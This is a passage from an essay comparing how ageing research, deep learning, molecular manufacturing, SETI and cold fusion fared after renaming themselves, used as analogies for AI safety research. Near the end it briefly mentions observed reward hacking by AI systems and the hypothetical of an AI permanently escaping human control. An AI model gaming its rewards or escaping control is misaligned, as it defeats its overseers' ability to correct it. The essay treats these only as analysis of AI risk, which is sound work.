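In the early 2000s Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist who had begun studying ageing, argued that medicine could keep people alive for centuries by repairing several kinds of damage in their bodies. In July 2005 *Technology Review* offered $20,000 to anyone who could show that his proposal did not deserve serious debate. That November, 28 scientists published a separate article saying that his programme had no scientific credibility. The magazine's judges later decided that nobody had won the prize, but added that most of his ideas were untested.

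Around this time, other researchers began to use the word "geroscience". Their central hypothesis is that ageing itself contributes to cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other illnesses, so a treatment that slowed ageing could delay several at once. They usually describe their aim as more years of good health. Biologists had studied ageing for decades before de Grey, and many of them wanted nothing to do with him, so geroscience was not simply his programme under a new name. But it shares with his programme the bold idea that medicine can change how fast people age.

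Governments can easily support research on healthy old age without seeking radical life extension. Rip and Voß cite Britain's research councils, which described "the ageing society" as a great challenge and planned a £486 million programme on lifelong health. They point out that the label "ageing research" covers far more than the biology of ageing, and could include research on quality of life or frailty.

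Geroscience also had results. The US National Institute on Aging pays three laboratories to test the same drugs on mice, so that one laboratory's mistake will not mislead everyone. In 2009 they reported that rapamycin lengthened life even when the mice first received it at about 20 months, which is roughly 60 in human terms. The age by which 90 per cent of the mice had died rose by 14 per cent for females and 9 per cent for males.

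Results in mice may not hold in people, and no drug has yet been shown to slow ageing in humans. One obstacle is that a trial of lifespan would take decades. Researchers therefore proposed giving the diabetes drug metformin to about 3,000 older people to see whether it delayed a group of diseases, but they spent years looking for the money. Meanwhile, private investors have put billions of dollars into companies that hope to reverse ageing. The more modest work on delaying disease has made the subject respectable, but it has not shown whether ageing can be reversed.

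### Neural networks and deep learning

Neural networks were unfashionable in the early 2000s. Researchers had studied them since the 1940s and had been disappointed more than once. By then, most machine learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to analyse, and papers on neural networks often had trouble getting past reviewers, even at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems.

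In 2004 a Canadian research organisation began funding a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton, which included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Two years later Hinton and two colleagues described a way to train a network with many layers by first training one layer at a time. The group promoted this work as "deep learning". The name accurately described networks with many layers, and it also helped the group avoid the term "neural networks", which reviewers associated with failure.

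A competition persuaded the rest of the field. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network in the yearly contest based on ImageNet, in which programs label photographs and may make five guesses for each. Their network's guesses missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best competing entry. Anyone could check the result, and within a few years nearly everyone in image recognition was using neural networks.

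Hinton and his students trained the winning network with a method from the 1980s, a large collection of labelled photographs and fast graphics chips, rather than the layer-by-layer method that had helped to launch the name "deep learning". The name and the Canadian money had helped a few people to continue until the data and the chips were good enough. Without a result like the one in 2012, the name might now be forgotten, as others have been.

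### Comparing the cases

| Programme | Who gained from the new words | What became of the original idea | What evidence settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Mostly chemists and materials scientists | It lost its name and got no federal research money | Very little, because nobody paid for the main experiments |
| SETI | Almost nobody in 1993, a few small projects after 2018 | It survived, largely on private money | Nothing yet about other civilisations |
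| Cold fusion | A small group of believers and a few careful sceptics | It survived outside mainstream science | Careful tests did not find the claimed effect |
| Life extension | Biologists who study ageing | It continues beside a more modest programme | Some drugs lengthen the lives of mice |
| Neural networks | The people who chose the new name | It took over the field | Networks won a public contest by a large margin |

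Renaming a field sometimes gave researchers time to look for evidence, but it never made up for a lack of it. Cold fusion's supporters have used a more neutral name for decades without producing an experiment that other laboratories can reliably reproduce. Drexler's central claim, by contrast, remained largely untested because the money went to other people's experiments. The lack of results therefore does not prove him wrong, nor does the size of the nanotechnology budget support his claim.

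Drexler's story may sound familiar to anyone who thinks that ordinary product research has taken over the word "alignment", or that the research problems left out the most important premises. But Drexler's rivals were the ones who took over "nanotechnology", whereas many of the people who restated AI risk were worried about it themselves. They also had sympathetic funders such as Open Philanthropy, so they could keep studying questions that most of the field ignored, while Drexler had no comparable share of the federal money for nanotechnology.

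NASA's search for extraterrestrial signals depended on one agency's budget, so a single vote could end it. Charities, companies and governments have all funded AI safety, and companies need some of its methods to make products they can sell. Astronomers can also keep listening for centuries, and a signal would settle their question whenever it arrived. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, that would settle the argument about AI risk, but too late for anyone to act on it.

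Cold fusion is one of the weakest comparisons for AI risk, though critics might like it best. Fleischmann and Pons claimed to have already produced fusion in their laboratory, so others could try to replicate the result. Most warnings about AI catastrophe are predictions about systems that do not exist yet, so there is no result to replicate. People who worry about AI have also made claims about existing systems, and some of these have held up well. For example, many groups have observed reward hacking. This supports part of the argument but does not show that a catastrophe will follow.

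Geroscience offers a closer parallel, because its researchers also rely on stand-ins for what they cannot easily test. A drug that works in mice may fail in people, just as a safety method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. However, geroscientists do not have to prove that their problem exists, because people age and die. They can also try another drug if one fails in a trial, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared that the first serious failure of a powerful AI system would leave no chance to try again.

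Safety researchers have a harder claim to prove than Hinton's group, with whom supporters of AI safety may prefer to compare themselves. Hinton's group were ignored for years and turned out to be right, but they had to show only that their networks could do something, and a contest could show that quickly. No single score can prove that a system will not do something, perhaps in circumstances that nobody has thought of. Besides, plenty of people who were ignored for years turned out to be wrong, including Combe.

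These five cases cannot support an estimate of how often reframing works, because they are well-known examples chosen for being interesting to compare. Programmes that changed their names and then disappeared are much harder to find, as are those that succeeded so completely that people forgot the old name. If neural networks are the only clear success among the five, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample.
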